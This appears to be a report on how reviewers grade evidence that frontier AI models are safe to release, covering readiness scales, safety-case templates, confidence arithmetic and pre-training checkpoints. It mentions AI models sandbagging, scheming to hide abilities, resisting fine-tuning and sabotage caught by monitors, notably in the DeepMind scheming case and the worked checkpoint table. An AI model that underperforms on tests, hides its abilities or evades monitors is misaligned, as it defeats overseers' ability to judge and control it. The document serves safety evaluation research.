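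*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) adapts technology readiness levels to AI in a nine-level scale called AIRL. A program, also called RAIL, applies the scale to a written description of a project. The level depends mainly on where the developers showed that the system works. A project can reach level 3 with benchmarks and level 5 with realistic tests on representative data from the intended use. It reaches level 7 with a pilot in actual use. Level 9 requires sustained operation, with monitoring for declining performance and a process for retraining.

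Developers tend to describe their projects generously, so the scale has several rules against inflated grades:

- The least mature essential part sets the level. If a project connects a proven database to a newly prototyped model, the whole project gets the prototype's level.
- Plans and aspirations do not count. "We will run a field trial" adds nothing until the trial has happened.
- A project doesn't inherit maturity from a component. A medical chatbot built on a widely used language model still has to earn its own level, and a deployed system under revision gets the level of the revised part.
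- When the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, the lower one applies.
- The evidence has to match the breadth of the claim. Success on one narrow task earns a lower level if the developers claim that the system works in general.

Known deficiencies can lower the level further. RAIL uses separate language-model reviewers for six areas: task specification, data access, data quality, the legality of data use, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. If a reviewer finds an explicit problem and can quote the passage, it caps the project at level 6 or level 4, depending on severity. Ordinary program code then takes the minimum of the caps and the level the tests earned. A final reviewer can lower the result but cannot raise it.

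Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten graduate theses from one institution. RAIL gave them an average level of 4.5. A single language model using an older AI version of the readiness scale gave them an average of 6.2 and placed six at level 7. One thesis got a 7 on the older scale largely because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. In another thesis, on detecting tomatoes, RAIL's data reviewer found an admission that the validation images were unbalanced between classes, which lowered the level from 5 to 4. A single model applying the same scale had missed the passage.

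The lower grades are probably more accurate, since few graduate theses produce a system that is nearly ready to deploy. But no experts graded the theses, so the test could not measure accuracy. It also used only one language model, run once.

If a description doesn't mention one of the six areas, RAIL applies no cap. This is fair to a thesis summary, which can't cover everything, but it would be dangerous in a safety review because a developer seeking approval for a release could avoid a cap by leaving the problem out.

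### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions with tools. Reviewers give a released version of an agent a level from 0 to 7 "stripes" by checking 40 capabilities, such as whether a run stops after a set number of steps. They rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately grade the evidence behind that rating.

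| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Could not assess | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own isolated environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

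A capability's contribution to the score is its rating divided by 3, times the credit. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation therefore contributes 1 × 0.50, or 0.50, which is slightly more than the 0.67 × 0.70, or about 0.47, from an adequate safeguard that reviewers found in the code. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they report the ratings and the evidence levels separately next to the score.

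They also set minimum requirements that high scores elsewhere cannot offset. For example, an agent with poor protection against malicious instructions in a web page cannot get more than one stripe, however well it does otherwise. Levels above two require evidence from actual runs, and the top level requires independent tests of every key safety behaviour.

The first test covered 30 public agents. The reviewers, all language models from one family, saw only code and documentation, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the other 12 had no definite level because the reviewers had not seen the files they needed. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When both the panel and the selection of files changed, only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. Whoever chooses the documents may therefore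 have a lot of influence over the grade.

AgentStripes' developers chose its weights and thresholds by judgment and revised the rules after seeing results for the same 30 agents they graded. Loosening one safety threshold would change the levels of 13 of them. Nobody has tested whether agents with more stripes fail less often, and Naik and colleagues advise against using the levels to approve an agent for deployment.

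### The maturity matrix

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader framework for outside reviewers, covering a system from the first idea to monitoring after deployment. Reviewers interview the people involved, collect documents, data and code, and fill in a maturity matrix. They grade each of its 41 rows twice, once for the process the team followed and once for the outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

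In the row on experimental design, a team is Lagging if it has no deliberate plan for real-world testing and Basic if its plan is loose. Intermediate requires a structured experiment in real conditions, with enough participants according to a power calculation, which estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect of a given size. Industry-Leading also requires a sound method and enough statistical power to trust the results.

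The overall rating runs from 1 to 4 and is determined by the weakest stage of development. A 1 means the reviewers did not get enough access to judge. One Lagging grade limits the system to a 2, and one Basic grade limits it to a 3. A 4 requires every grade to be at least Intermediate.

The three scales differ in how they treat missing evidence. RAIL ignores it, AgentStripes reports a range with the lower end first, and the matrix has a separate rating for it. For a release decision, either of the last two approaches is better, because ignoring missing evidence favours the developer.

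Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already withdrawn, and on a system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems, and six outside experts. Applying the framework revealed problems, including that the makers of the tagging tool had not properly consulted its intended users and had built something nobody wanted. But the researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to grade outcomes, so they tested only part of the matrix. One expert thought the framework was less suitable for general-purpose AI.

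### Grading one trial

Suppose a developer releases a model in December 2026 and argues that it would give novices little help in making a virus. As evidence, the developer cites the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The study was unusually well designed for this field. The team randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups, one with internet access but no AI, and the other with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, and the team had registered its main measure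 of success in advance.

That measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

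The table applies Flage and Aven's criteria to the claim that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve novices' success at this work, and to the developer's claim about its new model.

| Aspect | Models of mid-2025 | Model of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Moderate: the tasks were simplified, and nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory | Weak: assumes that the new model helps no more than the old ones did |
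| Data | Moderate: randomized and blinded, but only nine people completed the core tasks | Weak: no data on this model |
| Expert opinion | Moderate: forecasters had expected AI to raise completion from 12% to 27% | Weak: no agreement on how much help for novices is too much |
| Understanding | Moderate: there are plausible explanations for the small effect, but none is confirmed | Weak: no tested way to predict how help grows as models improve |
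| Overall | Moderate | Weak |

These grades involve judgment. A stricter reviewer might call expert opinion weak in the middle column too, because the forecasts were so far off, and that would make the whole column weak under the weakest-aspect rule. The data are only moderate because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

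The last column is weak for a different reason. The trial tested older models, and a larger trial in 2025 would have had the same problem. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 was available only for the last five days. The new model came out more than 15 months after the trial ended. The models in the trial often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents. This was one of the things that held them back, and a better model might not make those mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer such errors, and warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

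A trial that had found a large effect would have been more informative about the new model, because later models are usually at least as capable as earlier ones. The new model could have a large effect even if an earlier model had a small one.

The 2026 scales lead to similar conclusions. Under AgentStripes, a result lapses when the developer releases a new version, so the new model would be at E0 even if the old one had been independently tested. RAIL's rule on the breadth of claims would also count against the developer, whose evidence covers only older models. As a study of the mid-2025 models, the trial would earn at least Intermediate on the matrix's experimental design row, because the team based its sample size on a power calculation. A developer that had done no testing of its own would be rated Lagging.

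Repeating the trial for every release would be hard. By a standard approximation, each group would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer could first run a cheaper check of whether the new model still makes the sequence errors that hindered participants in 2025. If it doesn't, one likely explanation for the small effect no longer applies. The trial's weakness matters less to the decision if the developer also has strong safeguards that do not depend on its result.

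### One number or a profile

A single grade leaves out information a reviewer needs. "Weak" could describe a badly run study of the new model or a well-run study of an old one. The first needs a better design, while the second needs to be repeated on the new model.

Averages are worse, because they can hide a complete absence of evidence. Suppose one simulation scores 3 on five of Sandia's six elements and 0 on the comparison with experiments, while another scores 3 on three elements and 2 on the others. Both average 2.5, but nobody has compared the first one with experiments. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano recommended that anyone who must combine the scores should always give the minimum, average and maximum. These would be 0, 2.5 and 3 for the first simulation, and 2, 2.5 and 3 for the second.

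Developers can also aim for the grade instead of what it is supposed to measure. Naik and colleagues give examples for agents, such as a step limit so high that it never takes effect, or an approval step that approves everything by default. Someone who fabricated records of test runs could reach four stripes.

Reporting only the minimum would not solve this. The analyst who lost a strong grade by adding a crude model could regain it by deleting the model, and a developer could likewise raise its grade by deleting an embarrassing test. The minimum also becomes less reliable as the number of grades increases, and the maturity matrix has 82. If reviewers mistakenly gave the lowest grade 2% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a flawless system would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one, and therefore an overall grade of 2.

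A better arrangement is to decide which elements are essential before the developer submits any evidence, then publish the whole profile and name its weakest essential element. A poor extra test would appear in the profile without lowering the overall grade, but a missing essential test would still count against the release. Reviewers could see which entries the decision depends on and check those first, though a determined developer could still game individual entries. In the virus example, reviewers would first check the entry showing no data on the new model, a gap the developer can fill only by testing that model.

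## Testing the argument that links the evidence to safety

A safety argument can be wrong even when the tests behind it are good. Suppose a developer gives its new model 200 hacking puzzles under excellent conditions, the model solves almost none of them, and an outside laboratory gets the same result. The developer concludes that the model cannot help anyone attack a power grid. That conclusion follows only if people who attack power grids need the skills the puzzles measure. More puzzles would not show whether they do, so a reviewer has to check that assumption separately.

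### A template from 2024

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out such an argument for an imaginary model. They argue that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards, which is called an inability argument. The argument's top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

Nobody can test that claim directly, so the template breaks it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to settle with evidence. For attacks of a known kind, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. One example is a person with some technical skill but no security training trying to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators check this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which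 the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. These are proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues also list eight defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

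| What the developer must show | Main evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| It has picked the attacks that matter | Threat research, outside validation | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| A model that fails the puzzles cannot help much with real attacks | Expert opinion, experiments with people of known skill | Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on; combined scores may hide real abilities |
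| The model scored below the threshold, and testers drew out its full ability | Scores, records of the testers' methods, independent review | Other people may know better ways to enhance the model; some attackers have better training data; a scheming model may hide its ability even when testers retrain it |
| It would catch new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may come faster than the response; developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down |

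Most steps also assume that the sub-claims cover every case. Some of these assumptions are harmless, such as the assumption that every attack is of either a known or a new kind, which is true by definition. But the template also assumes, without evidence, that testers can miss an ability only because they didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A reviewer who checks only the claims with evidence attached would never examine this assumption.

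The table's last row is the weakest part of the argument. Its sub-claim is that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and the evidence is one monitoring system and two plans. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that nothing explains how this evidence establishes the claim. Their objection is fair, because a plan to take a model offline quickly cannot show that no attack will happen before then. The plan is even weaker evidence if the developer has published the model's weights. A reviewer could ask the developer to replace "no risk" with a claim the plans might support, such as a maximum response time.

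### Why the leading models have outgrown it

The template made sense for the models of 2024, but test results for the leading models of 2026 no longer support the argument. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further progress on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

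The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-defended company because, as AISI notes, they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model loses nothing by setting off alerts. Passing does not prove that a model could break into a bank. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the model would give little help even to a weak attacker, and that argument relied on models failing easier tests than these. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own "Critical" rating rules the argument out.

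*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers inability arguments strong and practical but expects developers to move on from them as models improve, because a model able to do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. It describes three alternatives. In a control argument, the model could do the harm but safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could do the harm but reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for the model. A developer can still argue inability for a small model, or for a danger other than hacking. Reviewers can break down the other kinds of argument in the same way.

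### What tests of ability take for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind any safety argument that relies on evaluations. Three of these assumptions apply to existing models.

One assumption is that evaluators have considered every relevant threat. To justify this for misuse, they would need good reason to believe that they can find every route a malicious person could find. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible with help from experts in each field, though it is harder when the attacker is a government. They think the assumption is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human has thought of.

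Another assumption is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the dangerous task. This is false if a model can do the dangerous task without the skill the proxy measures. For example, a model that cannot find flaws in software might still write an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The developer would have to test for that separately.

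Evaluators also assume that they have drawn out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model can do far better with the right prompt, with tools such as a web browser, or after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. To account for the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep improving their methods until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little gain. This is a sensible stopping rule, but testers can also stop making progress because they have missed a better method.

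For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers an advantage over attackers. Testers could fine-tune a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If testers still cannot get the model to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably cannot either. The advantage mostly disappears when a developer releases the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too. When the concern is a model acting on its own, testers have no weaker attacker to outperform, so they must bring out close to the model's full capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to show that testers had done this.

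Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues note that the examples may be too few or too similar, the training itself may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the examples do not contain. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Their partial remedy is a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, the conclusion can still hold when testers have missed some of its ability.

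Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. Developers often plan to watch for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when they see a precursor.

| Assumption | What would justify it | Barnett and Thiergart's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have considered every threat from the next models | A full map of future threats, or a strong argument that new models could not exploit unforeseen ones | Perhaps possible later for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own |
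| Proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Evidence that a model that fails the tasks lacks the precursor | As hard as for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | A reliable way to predict the order in which abilities appear | Not possible yet |
| Testers draw out the precursors fully | Better access and methods than attackers have, or results close to the model's true limit | As hard as for existing models |
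| Enough extra computing power separates the precursors from the danger | A way to predict the gap, and tests frequent enough to catch it | Not possible yet |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Honest records of computing power, data, model design and training methods | May be feasible |
| The forecasts are accurate | A record of successful forecasts | No such record yet |

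Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say that if the justification fails, developers should still run evaluations but should not use them to argue that a model is safe. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every evaluation-based argument about models acting on their own. A weaker version would still be useful, since decision-makers could at least see from the published list what the conclusion depends on.

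### A review of a published case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six, led by Stephen Barrett, reviewed the safety case, with each member working about one day a week for three months.

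DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause such harm because it lacks at least one of these. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises and definitions still need to be checked.

The team found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so claims that used the term could not be tested. They defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also wrote their own list of ways the model could cause harm, to check whether any were possible without stealth or awareness.

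DeepMind had argued that stealth is necessary because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The team looked for counter-examples and offered two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the team's own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were also accidents, so they do not show how easily a model could cause such damage on purpose. The CrowdStrike case still refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it.

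The team then asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They only weakly supported the claim that matters for release, which is that the model lacks such stealth in actual use. The results for situational awareness showed the same pattern. DeepMind had listed its own defeaters, but had not said how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable.

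Some of these gaps may be in the publication rather than in DeepMind's knowledge. The team had little contact with the company and could not tell whether the case had influenced a release decision or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, but praised it as clearer than most public justifications.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who finds no fatal flaw will still have doubts about individual steps. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four assumptions a case depends on: the developer covered the right threats, the proxy tasks are valid, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and they recorded the results correctly.

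If the assumptions are independent, the reviewer can multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

Another rule is to add up the doubts. Four doubts of 5% make 20%, so the confidence that all four assumptions hold is at least 80%. This lower bound holds even if the failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one assumption fails can never be more than the sum of the separate chances. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the same inequality but describes it as assuming independence. Confidence is exactly 80% if no two assumptions ever fail together, and 95% if all four always fail together.

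To guarantee 99% confidence by this method, the reviewer's doubts about the four assumptions can add up to at most 1%, an average of 0.25% each. The reviewer would have to be wrong about such assumptions at most once in 400 times.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of the Goemans template, the response to new kinds of attack. They expanded it into a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut down the model. The claim depended on seven components, which they gave made-up confidence levels between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these levels gave about 17% confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts gave 150%, so the lower bound on confidence was zero. Reaching 95% confidence in this one claim would require about 99.3% confidence in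 every component.

A confidence of 17% means that the argument probably fails to establish its claim. The claim could still be true, so this does not imply an 83% chance of disaster. The formula from Ord and colleagues connects confidence in an argument to risk. Suppose the developer's argument puts the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000, the reviewer is 81% confident in the argument, and the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 500.

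These calculations are only as accurate as the confidence levels used in them. Barrett and colleagues tried to get more consistent numbers by having 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o mini, estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The copies answered again after seeing a summary of the previous round, until their estimates roughly agreed or they reached the limit on rounds. The final estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the possibility that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning. If these estimates are right, the chance that none of the defeaters holds is at most 27%, whether or not the defeaters are independent of each other. Developers would normally try to fix these problems before relying on the case.

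Repeated runs of the method gave similar answers, but that shows consistency more than accuracy, since copies of one model share blind spots. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is modest evidence that the method can judge doubts about a safety case.

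Both rules also penalise thoroughness, because stating a hidden assumption adds another number below 100% and lowers the total, even though it makes the argument clearer. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method that Barrett and colleagues used, allow manual corrections for this, but these bring back the subjectivity. They recommend numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems, whereas a regulator would most want it for the more critical ones. In the DeepMind review, the two people who formally weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them think harder but its outputs were not directly useful.

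The numbers are more helpful for deciding what to work on. In the seven-day example, ruling out the worry that new attacks stay undetected for weeks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while ruling out the worry that managers would resist a shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues also consider how likely each worry is to be right and how much effort it would take to settle, and they would investigate detection first.

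A developer can also increase confidence by offering a second argument that does not depend on the first. If either of two independent arguments would be enough on its own, and the reviewer is 81% confident in each, the chance that at least one is sound is about 96%. As with repeated studies, a flaw shared by both would undo much of that gain.

### Making the case against release

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, and they may not look hard for reasons why it isn't. Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. The two sides would respond to each other over several rounds, partly in person, and regulators would fund the critics so that the risk case gets at least as much expert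 effort as the safety case.

The proposal draws on a warning from the engineer Nancy Leveson that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that assessors may not notice. It also draws on Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and suggested replacing safety cases with risk cases so that assessors would look for possible failures.

Barrett and colleagues support a similar division of labour, and give the example of an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. One person involved credited the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers did not want to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues hope that the two sides' biases will largely cancel out, as they are meant to in a courtroom. That seems optimistic when the developer knows much more about the model than its critics do.

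Feakins and colleagues point out that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether using both would help. The nearest thing to a trial for AI is the DeepMind review, which includes three "counter-cases" criticising the reliance on test results, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how DeepMind develops its models and runs its organisation. Writing them produced useful objections, but nobody has tested whether decision-makers judge better after reading both sides.

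A regulator would also have to decide what a risk case needs to prove. If developers must show that their models are safe, critics need only raise a serious doubt that the developers cannot answer. Requiring critics to show that a model is dangerous would shift the burden of proof back to them.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in established safety engineering, criticize most of the AI safety case proposals they reviewed for concentrating on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model and cites what it did not do as evidence that it is safe. In other industries, engineers start the case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. For an aircraft, they rely on design decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of a crash, and tests are one part of the case.

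For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include removing dangerous material from the training data or rejecting a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A case written only at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve decisions already made.

Goemans et al. and Clymer et al. both say they focus on release decisions, so part of the complaint is about scope. Feakins et al. did not show that their approach finds more problems. Their example draws its evidence from published research and does not follow one model through development. Still, a developer that waits until release to write its safety case may be unable to reconstruct why it made important choices during training.

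### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A sound safety case can still lead to a bad decision if the person who approves the release does not understand it. A written safety case used to be good evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can quickly produce a coherent document. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to test the decision-maker's understanding directly.

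The decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities. The table applies them to the 2024 cyber template.

| Ability | What the decision-maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Puts the argument into their own words | Tells a sceptical colleague why the testers used puzzles |
| Reason | Traces how the main claims follow from the evidence | Shows how puzzle scores lead to a claim about infrastructure |
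| Predict | Says what would happen to the case if something changed | Works out which claims fail if the company publishes the weights |
| Challenge | Comes up with plausible defeaters | Names an attack that does not need the skills in the puzzles |
| Revise | Says how the case would have to change to support the decision | Describes what could replace the inability argument once a model solves the puzzles |

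They do this for four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of the alternatives. The last can invalidate the rest. For example, an executive might understand everything about whether to release a model to the public next week but never have asked whether a small trial would be better.

One proposed exercise is to defend the case without AI help. In another, the decision-maker must respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw.

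Nobody could master every detail of a large safety case, so the method lets decision-makers rely on other people's understanding if they explain why that trust is justified. Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and mark whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an executive may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on an item, they must learn about it, justify relying on someone who understands it, or postpone the decision.

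Barrett and colleagues tested the method over 12 weeks with a team of four, who played experts and decision-makers at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent running on Gemini 2.5. The team first considered reusing DeepMind's safety case on scheming, but that case covered use inside Google and concerned harms far larger than the company's $10 million limit. It also had unresolved defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument. The team eventually replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a decision to invest in more safety work and evidence first.

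When team members prepared statements of their own understanding, they found gaps in it, even though they had helped build the case. This suggests that the exercise can reveal ignorance that ordinary work on a safety case does not. But the team designed the tests without anyone taking them, so the trial could not show whether the tests distinguish people who understand a case from people who can only talk about it fluently, or whether those who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also left open how a chief executive should justify relying on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

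## Judging what will be known at each stage of a model's development

By the time a safety case reaches the person who approves a release, the company has already trained the model, and its engineers may have used it for months. A reviewer who wants to influence the outcome has to start earlier and judge forecasts of what the company will know at each stage. GAO did this for weapons by asking program offices what they expected to know at later checkpoints. An AI model's development has at least three possible checkpoints: the start of the main training run, the start of use inside the company, and release to outsiders.

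### Three checkpoints

The main training run uses most of the computing power and is expensive to repeat. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that developers finish most of their risk work before it starts, because most of that work does not need the final model. The developer maps out how the model could cause harm and sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one for a sign of danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and one for a sign that safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. If a model reaches the danger threshold and its safeguards can't reach the matching one, development stops until they can.

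The developer also predicts which safeguards it will need by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. It recommends using a similar forecast to place the planned model in a provisional risk category. Protection against theft should start with the training run, because there are weights to steal from then on. During the run, the developer tests the unfinished model at intervals. These tests understate the model's full ability, because later training and better tools will add to it. But if the model is ahead of its forecast halfway through, the developer should plan for stronger safeguards.

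There are good reasons to treat use inside the company as a separate stage, although Caputo and colleagues do not. Engineers at an AI company may let a model work on the code, data and tests that they use to build and judge its successor. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), identifies this as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned model. Internal use can also start long before release. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

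Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. That analysis can appear after staff have started using the model, so it cannot serve as a checkpoint. However, the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section on a review process before internal deployment.

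Campos and colleagues leave two main tasks for the period before outside release. The developer measures the signs of danger on the real model and does open-ended red-teaming to find dangers nobody had listed. Caputo and colleagues add another round of tests after the developer installs the safeguards. They also want new tests after release if someone discovers a new way past the safeguards or a technique that makes the model more capable.

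### A worked comparison

The table below shows how GAO's comparison might look for an AI model. The developer, the requirements and the figures are imaginary. The review takes place on 1 January, just before the main training run. The developer plans to start using the model internally on 1 June and to release it on 1 September. Its experts have decided that a score of 180 on a general index of AI capability would mean danger.

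| Checkpoint | Required | Attained on 1 January | Projected for the checkpoint | Projected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 January | Harm scenarios and risk limits for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control | Hacking and biological weapons only | The same | Loss of control |
| Training, 1 January | Outside testers cannot steal the previous model's weights | They tried for a month and failed | The same | None |
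| Internal use, 1 June | A monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage by the new model | 70%, with the previous model | 90% | 5 percentage points |
| Release, 1 September | A filter stops 99% of expert attempts to get help with weapons | No filter yet | 99% | None |
| Release, 1 September | The new model scores at least 5 points below 180 | The previous model scored 164 | 173 | None |

The gap on loss of control is the easiest to close, because the developer can write the missing scenarios without the new model. Delaying training by a few weeks would probably be enough. The developer admits that the monitor will fall short. It could keep working on the monitor, or let only a few employees use the model until the monitor improves.

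The two rows for release look better than they are, because neither the filter nor the model whose score the developer predicts exists yet. Someone who read only the last column would give the filter as much credit as the theft protection, which survived a month of attacks. RAIL, the readiness scale for AI projects, avoids this by giving no credit for plans. GAO instead draws forecasts as dashed bars, which is more useful for an early review because a reviewer in January needs to know what the developer is counting on.

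### Extrapolating from trends and earlier models

The predicted score of 173 comes from the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Eight months at that rate would add 9.3 points to the previous model's 164.

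If progress were one and a half times as fast, the new model would score 178, 2 points below the danger threshold. If it were twice as fast, the model would score about 183 and be past the threshold on the day of release. The "None" in the last row therefore depends on an assumption about the pace of progress, which the reviewer should ask to see.

Estimates of progress also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the company's recent internal models made that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. A reviewer who sees only released models can therefore get the trend wrong even if the calculation is correct.

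Caputo and colleagues think scaling laws allow reasonable predictions for most high-risk models. They make exceptions for models that specialise in fields such as biology, and for reasoning models, which gain ability by working longer on each question.

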